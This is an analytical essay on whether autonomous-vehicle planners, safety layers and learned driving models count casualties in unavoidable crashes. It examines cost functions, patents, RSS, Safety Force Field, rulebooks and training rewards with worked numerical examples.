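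Bagnell (2024), in *AI Transparency*, adds that Aurora's system makes internal predictions that engineers can inspect, such as the colour of a traffic light or what another driver is about to do. These predictions limit what a rule can refer to. Bagnell points out that nobody can write "don't depart the roadway" unless the system represents the roadway in some way. A rule to minimise casualties would similarly need a prediction of how many people each trajectory would hit and how badly. Aurora's articles mention neither such a rule nor such a prediction. They also don't repeat the order of priority, pedestrians and cyclists first, that Urmson described in 2015 when he ran Google's project. They do report that Aurora simulated fatal truck crashes from 2018 to 2022 on the route between Dallas and Houston, and concluded that its system would have avoided all of them.

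### The PDM score

Researchers who compare driving systems need a scoring formula that everybody can see. A widely used one is the PDM score, which Dauner and colleagues introduced in 2024 with a benchmark called NAVSIM. PDM stands for Predictive Driver Model, a planner that ranks its own candidates in much the same way. The benchmark takes a trajectory covering the next four seconds, lets the other road users move as they did in a real recording, and calculates

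PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

The terms are:

- NC, no at-fault collision: 1 if there is none, ½ if the car hits a static object, 0 if it hits a road user;
- DAC, drivable area compliance: 1 if the car stays on the road, otherwise 0;
- EP, progress: from 0 to 1, compared with what a safe planner could achieve;
- TTC, time to collision: 0 if the car would soon hit something by holding its speed and heading, otherwise 1;
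- C, comfort: 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within set limits, otherwise 0.

A smooth, safe trajectory that makes 80% of the possible progress scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92. If the car brakes harshly and makes only 40% of the progress, it scores 0.58. The score is 0 whether the car hits one pedestrian or five, because the collision term, NC, multiplies everything else.

NC doesn't count victims, so hitting one person scores the same as hitting five. Its one crude severity weight penalises hitting a bollard less than hitting a person. The smooth trajectory above would still score 0.25 after hitting the bollard, with NC at ½ and TTC at 0. Tuning a system to this score therefore favours avoiding collisions and, when that isn't possible, hitting the bollard rather than a person.

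### One group of five, one person alone

Suppose that a car can brake or swerve. If it brakes, it has a 0.3 chance of hitting a group of five people, and it hits either all of them or none. If it swerves, it has a 0.6 chance of hitting one person who is standing alone. Three plausible scoring rules give these results:

| What the rule minimises | Brake | Swerve | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any collision | 0.3 | 0.6 | Brake |
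| Highest risk to any one person | 0.3 | 0.6 | Brake |
| Risks added up over people | 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | Swerve |

The sum in the bottom row is the expected number of people hit. If everyone hit is equally likely to be injured, it ranks the two manoeuvres in the same order as the casualty formula N(a). But an engineer could arrive at this sum without thinking about casualties, by writing a loop that adds a penalty for each obstacle.

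Apollo 9.0 adds up the penalties for near misses, with the same weight for every obstacle. If the car would pass 10 m in front of one pedestrian who is crossing its path, the penalty is 100,000, and for five pedestrians it is 500,000. In that limited sense Apollo does count people, as long as nobody gets hit. The penalty for a collision is infinite, however many pedestrians the car would hit.

The collision penalty in the 2018 path formula, C_collision, is large but finite. If the software adds it up over obstacles, a path through five pedestrians gets five times the penalty of a path through one, so the planner is counting victims. The formula's designers describe the number only as a way to spot unworkable paths. Roff argues that we should question the engineers who chose a car's objectives about its ethics. That seems right, but these engineers might truthfully reply that they never decided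 anything about numbers of victims.

Such a planner would still count boxes rather than people. A bus with forty passengers is one box. Five pedestrians standing close together may be five boxes or one, depending on how the car's perception software separates them, and that difference could change the manoeuvre.

A rule that ignores the number of casualties can also appear to count them. Suppose the five people are spread out along the road, and each has an independent 0.3 chance of being hit if the car brakes. The chance of hitting at least one of them is then 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83. A planner that minimises the chance of any collision now swerves, because the chance of a collision is only 0.6 if it does, but it gives five deaths no more weight than one. The rule that minimises the highest individual risk still selects braking.

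With access to the code, an assessor can distinguish these cases fairly quickly by checking a few things:

- **Whether the collision penalty is finite.** Infinite penalties can't add up to a count.
- **How the code combines obstacles.** Adding the penalties gives something like a count, while taking the largest does not.
- **How the code combines moments in time.** If it adds a penalty for every instant of overlap, a long lorry can cost more than a pedestrian simply because the boxes overlap for longer.
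- **What the penalty depends on.** If it varies only with the type of object or the speed of impact, it is a severity weight and not an estimate of expected harm.
- **Which manoeuvres the planner drafts.** If it never drafts a swerve, the scoring rule makes no difference to whether the car swerves.

If the code isn't available, the best way to tell which rule a planner uses is to vary the group size. In the example with the tightly packed group, a planner that adds up risks scores braking and swerving equally when the group has two people, because 2 × 0.3 equals 0.6, and it swerves when there are three. Under the other two rules, the planner brakes however large the group is.

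### Two patents that put numbers on harm

The Google patent by Teller and Lombrozo is probably the closest thing to a published price list for collisions. It is US patent 9,176,500, which the American patent office granted to Google on 3 November 2015 and which continues an application from May 2012. In its example of a traffic light hidden by a truck, the car could move into the left-hand lane for a better view, and the patent lists what might go wrong:

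| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses its present view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses information | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
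| The car can't easily make a planned right turn | 50 | 100% or 0% | 50 or 0 |

With no right turn planned, the penalties (magnitude times probability) add up to 8. Changing lanes raises the car's chance of reading the light correctly from 60% to 90%, which is worth 30 points in the example. The difference is 22, above the example's threshold of 10, so the car changes lanes. If it has a right turn coming up, the total penalty is 58 and it stays in its lane. The penalty for missing the turn is larger than the penalties for all the crash risks combined, which total 6.5, because missing the turn is certain and the crashes are very unlikely.

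In the patent's table, hitting a pedestrian has five times the magnitude of a collision with an oncoming vehicle. These magnitudes are severity weights, and the table has no multiplier for the number of pedestrians. But the method adds up bad events, so an engineer who listed each pedestrian as a separate event would in effect be counting them. The example isn't an emergency, and the patent describes its details as illustrative. In August 2022 the patent office granted Waymo another patent by Teller and Lombrozo under the same title, so the idea passed to the company that now runs the self-driving taxis.

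The other patent, *Post collision analysis-based vehicle action optimization for autonomous driving vehicles* (Zhu, Kong and Jiang, 2020), does concern emergencies, specifically what a car should do once it has worked out that a collision is inevitable. Two Baidu companies, one American and one Chinese, own US patent 10,549,749, which they applied for in March 2018 and received on 4 February 2020. According to the patent, the usual response is to slow down while holding the same heading, which may not cause the least damage. The car should instead calculate a collision cost for every object around it and steer towards the one with the lowest cost.

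In one version the cost is

total = object cost × hitting location cost × (speed cost + direction cost)

The object cost comes from a table that assigns a number to each type of object. Pedestrians get a higher number than vehicles, and people get a higher number than static obstacles. The speed cost grows exponentially with the difference in speed between the car and the object, and the direction cost grows exponentially with the difference in their headings. The hitting location cost falls as the point of impact gets further from the people inside the car. If x is that distance in metres, the patent's example formula, e^(1/x) − 1, gives 1.7 for an impact 1 m from the driver and 0.65 for an impact 2 m away.

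A second location cost covers the people in or on the other object, and it is zero for a static object. The patent lets a designer add or multiply the two location costs, and the choice has large ethical consequences. Adding them still counts the passengers' location cost, but multiplying them makes the whole cost zero for any static object, so a concrete pillar becomes the best thing to hit at any speed, even one that would kill the passengers.

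Zhu and colleagues describe a car that deliberately picks what to hit in order to limit injury, which is closer to the popular picture than anything in Apollo's published planners. It still doesn't count casualties. The method scores objects one at a time, and it assumes that a vehicle has at least a driver inside, with no larger estimate for a bus. Applied to the group of five and the person alone, it would give each of the six the same object cost, so the choice would depend on speeds, angles and points of impact. The method also leaves out the probability of hitting each object. Zhu and colleagues also say, elsewhere in the same document, that the car may select the manoeuvre that maximises its own occupants' safety, which is a different objective.

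Neither patent shows that any car works this way. A patent lets its owner stop others from using a method, even if the owner has never built or used it. Companies also patent ideas to keep rivals from patenting them, and they tend to list as many variants as they can.

Zhu and Kong also helped write the 2018 paper on the planner in Baidu's Apollo, which appeared four months after the patent application. The obstacle cost in that paper does not depend on the type of object. This suggests that Baidu was not using the patented method, but the evidence is weak because the paper explicitly leaves further safety design out of its scope. An assessor could check a particular Baidu vehicle by searching its software for the patent's most distinctive part, the table that gives each type of object a collision cost.

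## Fixed safety rules and fallback manoeuvres

When every speed profile in Apollo's planner ends in a collision, the planner reports a failure and fallback rules take over. Other developers also add fixed rules around their planners, in layers that act one after another as the danger grows. In normal driving, distance rules keep the car far enough from other road users to stop in time. A safety layer checks each trajectory from the planner. If a crash is still imminent, automatic emergency braking acts without waiting for the planner. After a fault or a crash, a fallback manoeuvre takes the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop in the safest place it can reach.

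These safety layers can overrule the planner, so a casualty count in the planner's code would not be enough to predict how the car behaves. If a planner calculated that swerving into one person would spare five, a safety layer that rejects every trajectory containing a collision would block the swerve. The car would then follow its fallback rule.

### Mobileye's following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model behind Mobileye's five rules. RSS turns the duty of care, the legal requirement to take reasonable care not to harm others, into distances and responses that a computer can check. The first rule is not to hit someone from behind.

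Take two cars in one lane, the rear one at speed v_r and the front one at v_f. In the worst case that RSS considers, the front car suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking anyone could reasonably expect. The rear car needs a response time ρ before it reacts, and during that time it may still be speeding up, at a rate of at most a. Then it brakes at b_min or harder. The distances are:

- rear car, before braking: v_r ρ + ½aρ², by which time its speed is v_r + aρ;
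- rear car, while braking: (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_min;
- front car, while braking: v_f² / 2b_max.

The gap has to cover whatever the rear car travels beyond the front car's distance, so the minimum safe distance is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max

or zero if the result is negative. For two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², minimum braking of 4 m/s² and maximum braking of 8 m/s², this gives 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m.

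The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 22 m |
| Front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 45 m |
| Response time of 1 s | 57 m |
| Front car may stop dead | 65 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these numbers, because the numbers determine what a driver may assume about everyone else. If the car had to allow for the vehicle ahead stopping instantly, it would leave gaps so long that normal traffic couldn't flow. But if the vehicle ahead brakes harder than the car has assumed, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a rear car starts 40 m behind and has allowed for the front car braking at no more than 8 m/s². If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² and the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 23 km/h.

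Once the gap falls below the safe distance, RSS defines the situation as dangerous and requires a "proper response". After the response time, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. A similar formula sets the safe sideways distance. Two vehicles are in danger only when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car driving alongside another vehicle must therefore stop drifting towards it but need not brake.

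RSS sets a separate limit on the car's acceleration for each nearby road user, and the car follows the strictest one. Five pedestrians standing together in the road produce the same limit as the nearest of them would alone, so the number of people at risk does not affect the response.

### When someone else breaks the rules

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues precisely define the last of the five rules, which covers avoiding one accident without causing another. It applies when a situation is already dangerous and the other road user has failed to respond properly. The car then predicts that the offender will carry on as before, and looks for a manoeuvre that avoids the collision and ends in a safe position. The manoeuvre is "legal" only if it begins within RSS's limits with respect to every other road user and keeps its braking, acceleration and sideways movement within set bounds. If a legal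 manoeuvre exists, the car must take it.

If no such manoeuvre exists, the rule requires nothing beyond the car's basic proper response. If a pedestrian is ahead and a cyclist is close on the left, steering left isn't legal because it would break the sideways limit for the cyclist. The car brakes for the pedestrian, even if braking can't prevent the collision. The model doesn't compare the two people's injuries.

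RSS does define who is to blame. In one example, a pedestrian waits at a crossing with a red light while a car approaches on green. RSS allows the car to proceed as if she will stay on the pavement. If she steps out when the car is too close to stop, and it hits her, the car is not responsible. An RSS car can therefore injure people without being at fault under its own rules, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge.

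### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

NVIDIA, which makes chips and driving software, has a rival model. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes it. The model starts with a safety procedure, which for a car means braking firmly to a stop on a steady course. For each road user, the software works out the region of space and time that the procedure would sweep through over the next few seconds, called the road user's claimed set. When two claimed sets are about to overlap, both road users must carry out the safety procedure or do something at least as good.

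The software measures the overlap to judge what is "at least as good". One measure that Nistér and colleagues suggest is the time from the first contact between the claimed sets until both road users would have stopped. For a car braking steadily towards a fixed obstacle, this time is the impact speed divided by the braking rate, so a car that would hit at 7 m/s while braking at 8 m/s² has an overlap of about 0.9 s. Reducing the overlap therefore also tends to lower the impact speed.

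A swerve passes the test if it reduces the overlap at least as much as braking would. A car may swerve away from a vehicle closing in from one side, but if vehicles are closing in from both sides, it has to brake hard and follow the road. Because the test applies to each road user separately, a swerve that would help five people ahead fails if it makes things worse for one cyclist alongside. The safety procedure always passes, so the car always has a permitted action.

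NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Interface* documents a development version of the software, which by default holds the steering angle fixed and brings the car to a stop. This is close to the straight-line braking that Davnall defends, except that a car already in a bend keeps turning. In an NVIDIA sample program, the software checks a proposed steering angle and acceleration and corrects them if they are unsafe.

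RSS builds right of way into the safe distance, while Nistér and colleagues leave it to a separate layer so that collision avoidance doesn't depend on the car reading a traffic light correctly. Their car must brake for a pedestrian who steps out against the light, even if a collision is inevitable. They are also warier of evasive manoeuvres, which could interfere with other road users in unpredictable ways.

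### Emergency braking and the final stop

Automatic emergency braking predates self-driving cars and is now common in ordinary ones. It detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes. The *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) from the robotaxi company Motional describes emergency braking that runs alongside the main driving system as an independent layer, with its own sensing and control hardware. This layer may still brake for a pedestrian the main system has missed.

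This layer has to act late enough to avoid false alarms, but early enough for braking to help. At 50 km/h, with braking of 8 m/s², the car must start braking at least 0.87 s before it would hit the obstacle in order to stop in time. A system that only brakes doesn't choose whom to hit. However, it can interfere with a planner that is trying to steer, because hard braking uses grip that the swerve needs. It is unclear from Motional's short description which command takes priority. An assessor should ask, since a car whose planner chose to swerve might instead brake nearly straight ahead.

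A minimal risk manoeuvre usually begins with a fault. Motional monitors its cars' software, sensors, communications and other safety-critical parts. When a fault is serious enough, the car slows under control and comes to a safe stop suited to the road. The manoeuvre also begins if the self-driving computer loses contact with the unit that passes its commands to the vehicle. After a crash, the car is supposed to stay in a safe state, preserve its data and stay out of self-driving mode until staff have cleared it.

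"Minimal risk" here means that stopping is considered less risky than driving on with a fault. It doesn't mean that the software has estimated everyone's risk of injury. A fixed instruction to pull over can itself cause harm, as when a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco pulled over in 2023 with a pedestrian trapped beneath it. Motional's cars record collisions, minimal risk manoeuvres and disengagements, when the self-driving system hands over control or switches off. An assessor might learn from such records whether the planner or a fallback layer was in control when the car braked.

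### Rulebooks and the least bad outcome

RSS and the Safety Force Field both fall back on braking when nothing else is allowed. With ranked rules, a car can instead compare several bad outcomes and choose between them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how nuTonomy, a company whose work later passed to Motional, specified its cars' behaviour.

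In a rulebook, each rule assigns every possible outcome a score, which is zero if the outcome complies and rises with the seriousness of the violation. The rules are ranked by priority. In the simplest case, where no two rules share a rank, the planner compares two outcomes on the top rule and chooses the one with the smaller violation. It considers the next rule only if the two are tied.

A rulebook rules out no outcome absolutely. Censi and colleagues say that when every outcome is catastrophic, the car must "choose the least catastrophic option". A rulebook can therefore rank collisions, whereas Apollo's infinite penalties make them all equally unacceptable.

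One of their experiments shows how much the order matters. A Renault Zoe was driving on the left at 9.5 m/s when its planner received false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 m away, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving towards it at 1 m/s. The researchers limited braking to 3.5 m/s², so a collision was unavoidable. They measured the violation as the car's expected speed on impact.

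With a single rule covering all collisions, the planner steered the Zoe into the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to slow down. The researchers then split the rule in two, giving higher priority to avoiding collisions for which the Zoe would be at fault than to avoiding those somebody else had caused. The planner now kept the Zoe in its lane, where it hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. Braking in a straight line, the Zoe would have hit that vehicle at about 4.1 m/s, and one extra metre of braking distance would have reduced this to about 3.4 m/s. Splitting the rule therefore avoided blame but made the crash somewhat harder.

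Censi and colleagues report that nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, and estimate that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". They rank human safety first and consider every other priority open to debate. They think regulators, rather than engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability after public discussion.

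These statements may not describe how Motional's cars drive now. The 2019 paper states that its examples may not represent the company's products. Motional has since described moving to "Large Driving Models", neural networks trained on large sets of driving data. A rulebook could still govern such a network or check its output, but an assessor would need Motional to confirm this.

### Urmson's order, and why an order is not a count

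The order Urmson gave for Google's cars in 2015 (pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then stationary objects) is also a set of ranked rules. To follow it, a car only needs to put each object in a rough category. In the same talk, which the Daily Herald reported, Urmson said the cars didn't know who was on the pavement or in a crossing, and that nobody could judge one person's worth against another's, "convict versus nun".

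If the order is strict, it can conflict sharply with casualty minimisation. Suppose, using invented figures, that a car has a 2% chance of hitting a pedestrian if it stays in its lane. Steering away removes that risk but carries a 90% chance of hitting a car with four people inside. A collision would have an 80% chance of injuring the pedestrian, or a 20% chance of injuring each person in the car.

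| | Stay in lane | Steer away |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hitting a pedestrian | 0.02 | 0 |
| Chance of hitting a vehicle | 0 | 0.9 |
| Expected number injured | 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 | 0.9 × 4 × 0.2 = 0.72 |
| Strict order chooses | | ✓ |
| Casualty minimisation chooses | ✓ | |

Under the strict order, the car would make the same choice even if the pedestrian's risk were one in a million and the other vehicle were a full bus. Few engineers would want that, so a working system probably ignores very small risks or uses large weights instead of strict ranks. If hitting a pedestrian counted ten times as much as hitting a vehicle, the car in the example would stay in its lane, since 10 × 0.02 is less than 0.9.

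Ranking the rules is also not enough to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, because both outcomes violate the same rule. The choice depends on how the rule measures violations. If it records only whether the car hits a pedestrian, the two outcomes tie. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy that the car transfers to human bodies instead. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated tests for driving systems, uses a similar measure. It ranks collisions with pedestrians and cyclists above collisions with vehicles, and scores them by adding up the energy changes for everyone the car hits.

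That sum is a count weighted by speed. If each pedestrian weighs 75 kg and is thrown forward at the speed of the car, hitting two people at 10 m/s transfers 7,500 joules, while hitting one at 15 m/s transfers about 8,400, so under this rule the car would hit the two. If the speeds were equal, it would hit one person rather than two. A design that its makers call ranked rules can therefore count victims within a rank, so an assessor should read the formula for each rule as well as the order.

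Conversely, a strict order can be mistaken for a set of weights. Chang and colleagues combine violations into a single number by giving each rule a weight of 2 raised to the number of rules below it. With four rules in strict order, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Breaking the top rule adds 8 to the total and breaking all the others adds only 7, so no combination of lesser violations can outweigh it. The weights only preserve the order of the rules and don't mean that a collision is twice as bad as breaking the second rule.

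A car's behaviour seldom shows which of these designs it uses. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that swerved into the next lane, almost into oncoming traffic, when a scooter rider fell onto the road in front of it. They infer that avoiding the rider had priority over keeping to the lane. But a strict order of priorities, a severity weight or a count of casualties would each have produced the same swerve.

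### How Waymo and NVIDIA check a learned driver

Many of today's planners are neural networks, which nobody can read like a list of rules, so developers add a separate check on what the network proposes. Waymo described its validation layer in December 2025. Besides trajectories, its main driving model outputs an explicit description of the scene, including objects, their attributes and the road layout. This description makes it possible to check a trajectory while the car is driving.

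In August 2026 Waymo called the layer independent. The layer is itself "AI-based" and draws on reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) and on reasoning inspired by generative AI, so an assessor can't expect to find a short formula like the RSS distance. The layer may also not be fully independent. According to Waymo's earlier account, the component that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If that component overlooked a pedestrian, the check might overlook her too, unless the layer has other information.

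In the August post, Waymo argues against relying on a single end-to-end model, a network that turns sensor data directly into steering commands, because people can't easily tell how such a network reaches a decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, added in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems had failed to meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale on which it operates. He said that even the best models hallucinate and that a car can't undo its mistakes. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies pursuing end-to-end systems, and says stricter standards would favour Waymo because of its long head start. Neither the post nor the interview gives test results, so outsiders can't judge how much safety the extra layer adds. Waymo's case for being able to inspect a system is stronger, since a rule about pedestrians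 needs some explicit representation of pedestrians.

NVIDIA runs two complete driving systems side by side in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. According to NVIDIA, an end-to-end model does the core driving, while a "classical" stack, conventional software with separate stages, adds redundancy and guardrails. A diagram in an NVIDIA brief (2025) shows both systems feeding into a choice between a validated end-to-end plan and a fallback plan. TechDefused, reporting from the CES technology show, says that a "policy and safety evaluator" determines which system is active at any moment, and that engineers can fully trace the classical stack's behaviour. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* also lists the evaluator among the parts that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described.

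The CLA is a driver-assistance car, so a person must supervise it and act as the last safeguard. NVIDIA also lists emergency braking and evasive steering among the software's features, and says they protect pedestrians and cyclists as well as vehicles.

Lorries are getting similar designs. Torc plans to launch a driving system for Daimler's Freightliner lorries in 2027. The system combines a learned driving model with hand-written rules, and an arbitration step keeps the model from breaking the basic rules of driving.

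### When every option fails the check

Waymo and NVIDIA have not published what their cars do if no trajectory passes the safety check. Waymo calls its checking layer a "hard backstop" but doesn't say what command the car receives after a rejection. NVIDIA's diagram shows a fallback plan, but not what happens if that plan also leads to a collision. Companies also haven't published the thresholds at which a check rejects a trajectory, or the rules for switching between two systems.

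The gap matters because a check that only passes or fails trajectories can't rank two that both fail, so another rule has to take over. That rule might trigger a preset stop, as in the Safety Force Field, or use the last trajectory that passed. It might also pick the trajectory that violates the constraints least, as a rulebook does, in which case whether the number of people matters depends on how violation is measured. Waymo's public statements don't rule out a casualty count in this rarely used part of the software. A preset stop seems more likely because it is much simpler to test and to defend in court, but that is a guess about engineering habits.

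An assessor with access to the company should ask whether the check returns a score or only a pass or fail, and which command reaches the brakes and steering when every trajectory fails. A useful simulated test puts people in the way of every trajectory, then varies the number of people in one path. Ordinary near misses don't show what the car does when every trajectory fails, because in those at least one passes.

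### Where fixed rules help and where they fail

The great advantage of a fixed rule is that people can check it before anyone gets hurt. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that to show by driving that a system causes no more than one fatal accident in a billion hours, a company would have to cover about 30 billion miles, and start again after every change to the software. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are less than 1% of that. A rule such as the RSS distance allows a mathematical proof instead. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of systems that combine software with physical motion, to prove that cars obeying RSS do not collide in the lengthwise direction. It also carried the proof over to Python code that runs in simulation.

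The proof assumes that cars brake within the stated limits, and it can't show that the car's sensors measured the gap correctly. Still, a fixed rule makes a crash easier to investigate. Anyone with the speeds and distances from a log can calculate whether the car was keeping its safe distance and when it should have started to brake.

Rules that depend on categories fail when the category is wrong. Under Urmson's order, a fallen scooter rider whom the software mistakes for debris drops from the highest priority to the lowest. Before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its software had repeatedly changed its classification of her. Nistér and colleagues propose running the safety calculation on three or more separate perception systems and allowing only what the majority allows. This helps against a random mistake by one system, but much less if all of them were trained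 on similar data with few examples of people lying in the road.

A car that assumes the worst too often will brake needlessly. The Safety Force Field can assume that an inattentive pedestrian may run in any direction at top speed. A car at 50 km/h takes about 1.7 s to stop at 8 m/s², and in that time a person running at 3 m/s covers about 5 m. The car would therefore have to slow down for almost everyone on the pavement. RSS avoids this on some roads by assuming that people on the pavement will stay there, which lets traffic flow but does not require the car to slow down before a child runs out.

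## What learned drivers are trained to do in an emergency

Anyone can look up what a fixed rule such as RSS requires when a child runs into the road, but a learned driver may have no such rule. Training gradually adjusts its neural network until the network's trajectories score well on a training objective. No part of the finished network is labelled "collision penalty", and the car doesn't calculate the objective while it drives.

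An assessor therefore has to start with the training objective and the recordings or simulated traffic the company used. This is weaker evidence than a planner's code, because it shows which behaviour the training favoured in situations that came up, and the network may behave quite differently in situations that didn't. Developers use two kinds of objective, often one after the other. Imitation learning scores a trajectory by how closely it matches a human driver's. Reinforcement learning scores the results of the network's own driving, usually in simulation.

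### Copying human drivers

Alpamayo, NVIDIA's driving VLA (a learned driver that also writes text about its decisions), is unusually well documented. Its language model receives camera images and the car's recent motion and writes a short explanation of what the car should do. A second network, the action expert, then produces the trajectory. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes 80,000 hours of driving data from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries. In each example, the model gets two seconds of a recording and has to reproduce what the driver did over the next six seconds.

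The action expert learns by a method called flow matching, which *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) also sets out. Let *a* be the human driver's recorded action and ε some random noise. Training mixes the two in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

z = (1 − t)ε + t·a

The network sees the mixture z and the scene, and has to guess the direction from the noise to the driver's action, which is a − ε. If v is its guess, training lowers the error

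‖v(z, scene) − (a − ε)‖

Suppose the driver braked at 8 m/s², so *a* is −8, and the noise is 2. Halfway between them, z is −3, and the correct output is −10, which is −8 minus 2. To drive, the network starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions to a complete trajectory, in ten steps by default. Because the starting point is random, the same scene can produce different manoeuvres, so a single test run is weak evidence of how the network will behave.

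This formula has no term for collisions or pedestrians. Steering slightly too far left gets the same penalty as steering slightly too far right, even if there is a cyclist on the left. A network also scores better if it copies human reaction times. If a driver took 0.65 seconds to respond to a pedestrian, the recording shows the car holding its speed for that long, and a network that braked at once would get a worse score. When there is little time to brake, that delay can more than double the impact speed.

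Imitation teaches even less about crashes, because the recordings contain so few. At an average of 40 km/h, 80,000 hours of driving cover 3.2 million km. The United States has a little over one road death per 160 million km driven, so recordings of that length have perhaps a one-in-forty chance of including a fatal crash. A crash in which the driver could have chosen between victims would be much rarer.

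NVIDIA's selection of clips affects what the model can learn about danger. Labellers discard recordings of illegal or unsafe driving but keep some "risky driving" clips, in which the driver brakes or moves aside for a hazard such as an oncoming vehicle crossing into the lane. They choose a label for the driver's decision from a fixed list, which includes yielding and briefly leaving the lane to get around a hazard, but has no option for choosing between collisions. The suggested details for important objects are type, position and motion. Labellers can add others, but the number of people is not on the suggested list.

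### A published reward, term by term

Reinforcement learning can produce crashes in simulation as often as engineers like. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained drivers this way on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they eventually hope to use one in a real car. One network drives all the moving vehicles in a small area of the simulated city, an arrangement called self-play, while simulated pedestrians cross on fixed paths. The main parts of the reward are:

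| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint (about 5 seconds apart) | +0.25 |
| Hitting another vehicle while travelling at v m/s | −C × (1 + 0.1v) |
| Hitting the edge of the road at v m/s | −D × (1 + 0.1v) |
| Crossing the stop line at a red light | Between 0 and −1 |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering above 3 m/s² | Between 0 and −0.01 per tenth of a second |

Smaller terms reward staying near the middle of the lane and facing the right way. The coefficients C and D vary at random between 0 and 1, so that the traffic includes both careful and reckless drivers. For testing, the researchers set both to 1.

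The collision penalty depends on speed. With C at 1, the penalty for a collision at 50 km/h is 2.4, more than the total reward for all eight waypoints on the longest route. At 18 km/h it is 1.5. The moving car has nearly eight times as much energy at the higher speed, so the penalty gives rather little weight to severity. It also uses only the car's own speed, so a car travelling at 10 m/s gets the same penalty for hitting an oncoming car as for hitting a parked one.

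The penalty doesn't depend on who is hit. The published list has no separate term for pedestrians. The network also doesn't receive each object's type, because the researchers' real perception system can't distinguish pedestrians from vehicles. The network could still infer the type from an object's size and speed.

The formula doesn't include the number of victims either. When C is at least 0.5, the first collision ends the simulated drive, so a later collision can't add to the penalty. Sisask and colleagues say this mirrors the real world, where a drive ends after a collision, but a real car can hit one person and roll on into another.

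The coefficients also determine whether braking is worth the discomfort. The strongest braking available in this simulation is 4 m/s², half of what a car can manage on a dry road, so training never includes a full emergency stop. Stopping from 50 km/h takes 3.5 seconds and incurs a discomfort penalty of up to 0.35. Braking is still worthwhile for a driver with C at 1, but one with C at 0.1 would lose only 0.24 by hitting the other car, so on these two terms alone it scores higher by not braking.

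A reward can also produce behaviour its designers never intended. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations by one of their models in another simulator. In about 16% of them, the car avoided the stop line by driving in the oncoming lane, because in training the line crossed only the lane entering the junction.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses a simpler reward. A simulated driver gets 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. Speed and type of victim don't change the penalty. The collision penalty applies at most once at each moment, but the drive continues after a collision, so penalties can add up. A car would lose 0.75 for striking five people at the same instant but could lose 3.75 for striking them one after another.

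Drivers trained by self-play can also do worse around drivers unlike themselves. This matters in emergencies, when a safe manoeuvre depends on what other people do. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that drivers trained for 100 billion steps seldom collided with copies of themselves, but that this low collision rate did not hold in traffic controlled by a different driving model. *SPACeR* (2025) notes that drivers trained only to maximise a reward may behave unpredictably around humans, and adds a reward for driving as humans do.

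### Alpamayo's reinforcement-learning stage

NVIDIA trained Alpamayo by imitation first and then by reinforcement learning. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, the second stage rewards good written reasoning, which another AI model grades from 0 to 5, and trajectories that match the reasoning. A third part scores the trajectory itself:

r = λ₁‖x − x_expert‖² + λ₂·I(collision) + λ₃·J

x is the model's trajectory, x_expert is the human driver's, and J measures jerk. I(collision) is 1 if the trajectory hits an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The weights λ have to be negative for these terms to act as penalties, but the paper doesn't give their values alongside the formula. Whatever the values, the collision term gives the same penalty for hitting one person at walking pace as for hitting five at 50 km/h.

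NVIDIA's AlpaGym lets developers train Alpamayo further in a simulator where each action changes what happens next. NVIDIA's example reward gives 1 for progress, −10 for any collision, −5 for leaving the road and −0.01 for distance from the recorded path. With these weights, a car should leave the road if that is the only way to avoid a crash. NVIDIA describes the example as a deliberately simple first reward for developers to extend.

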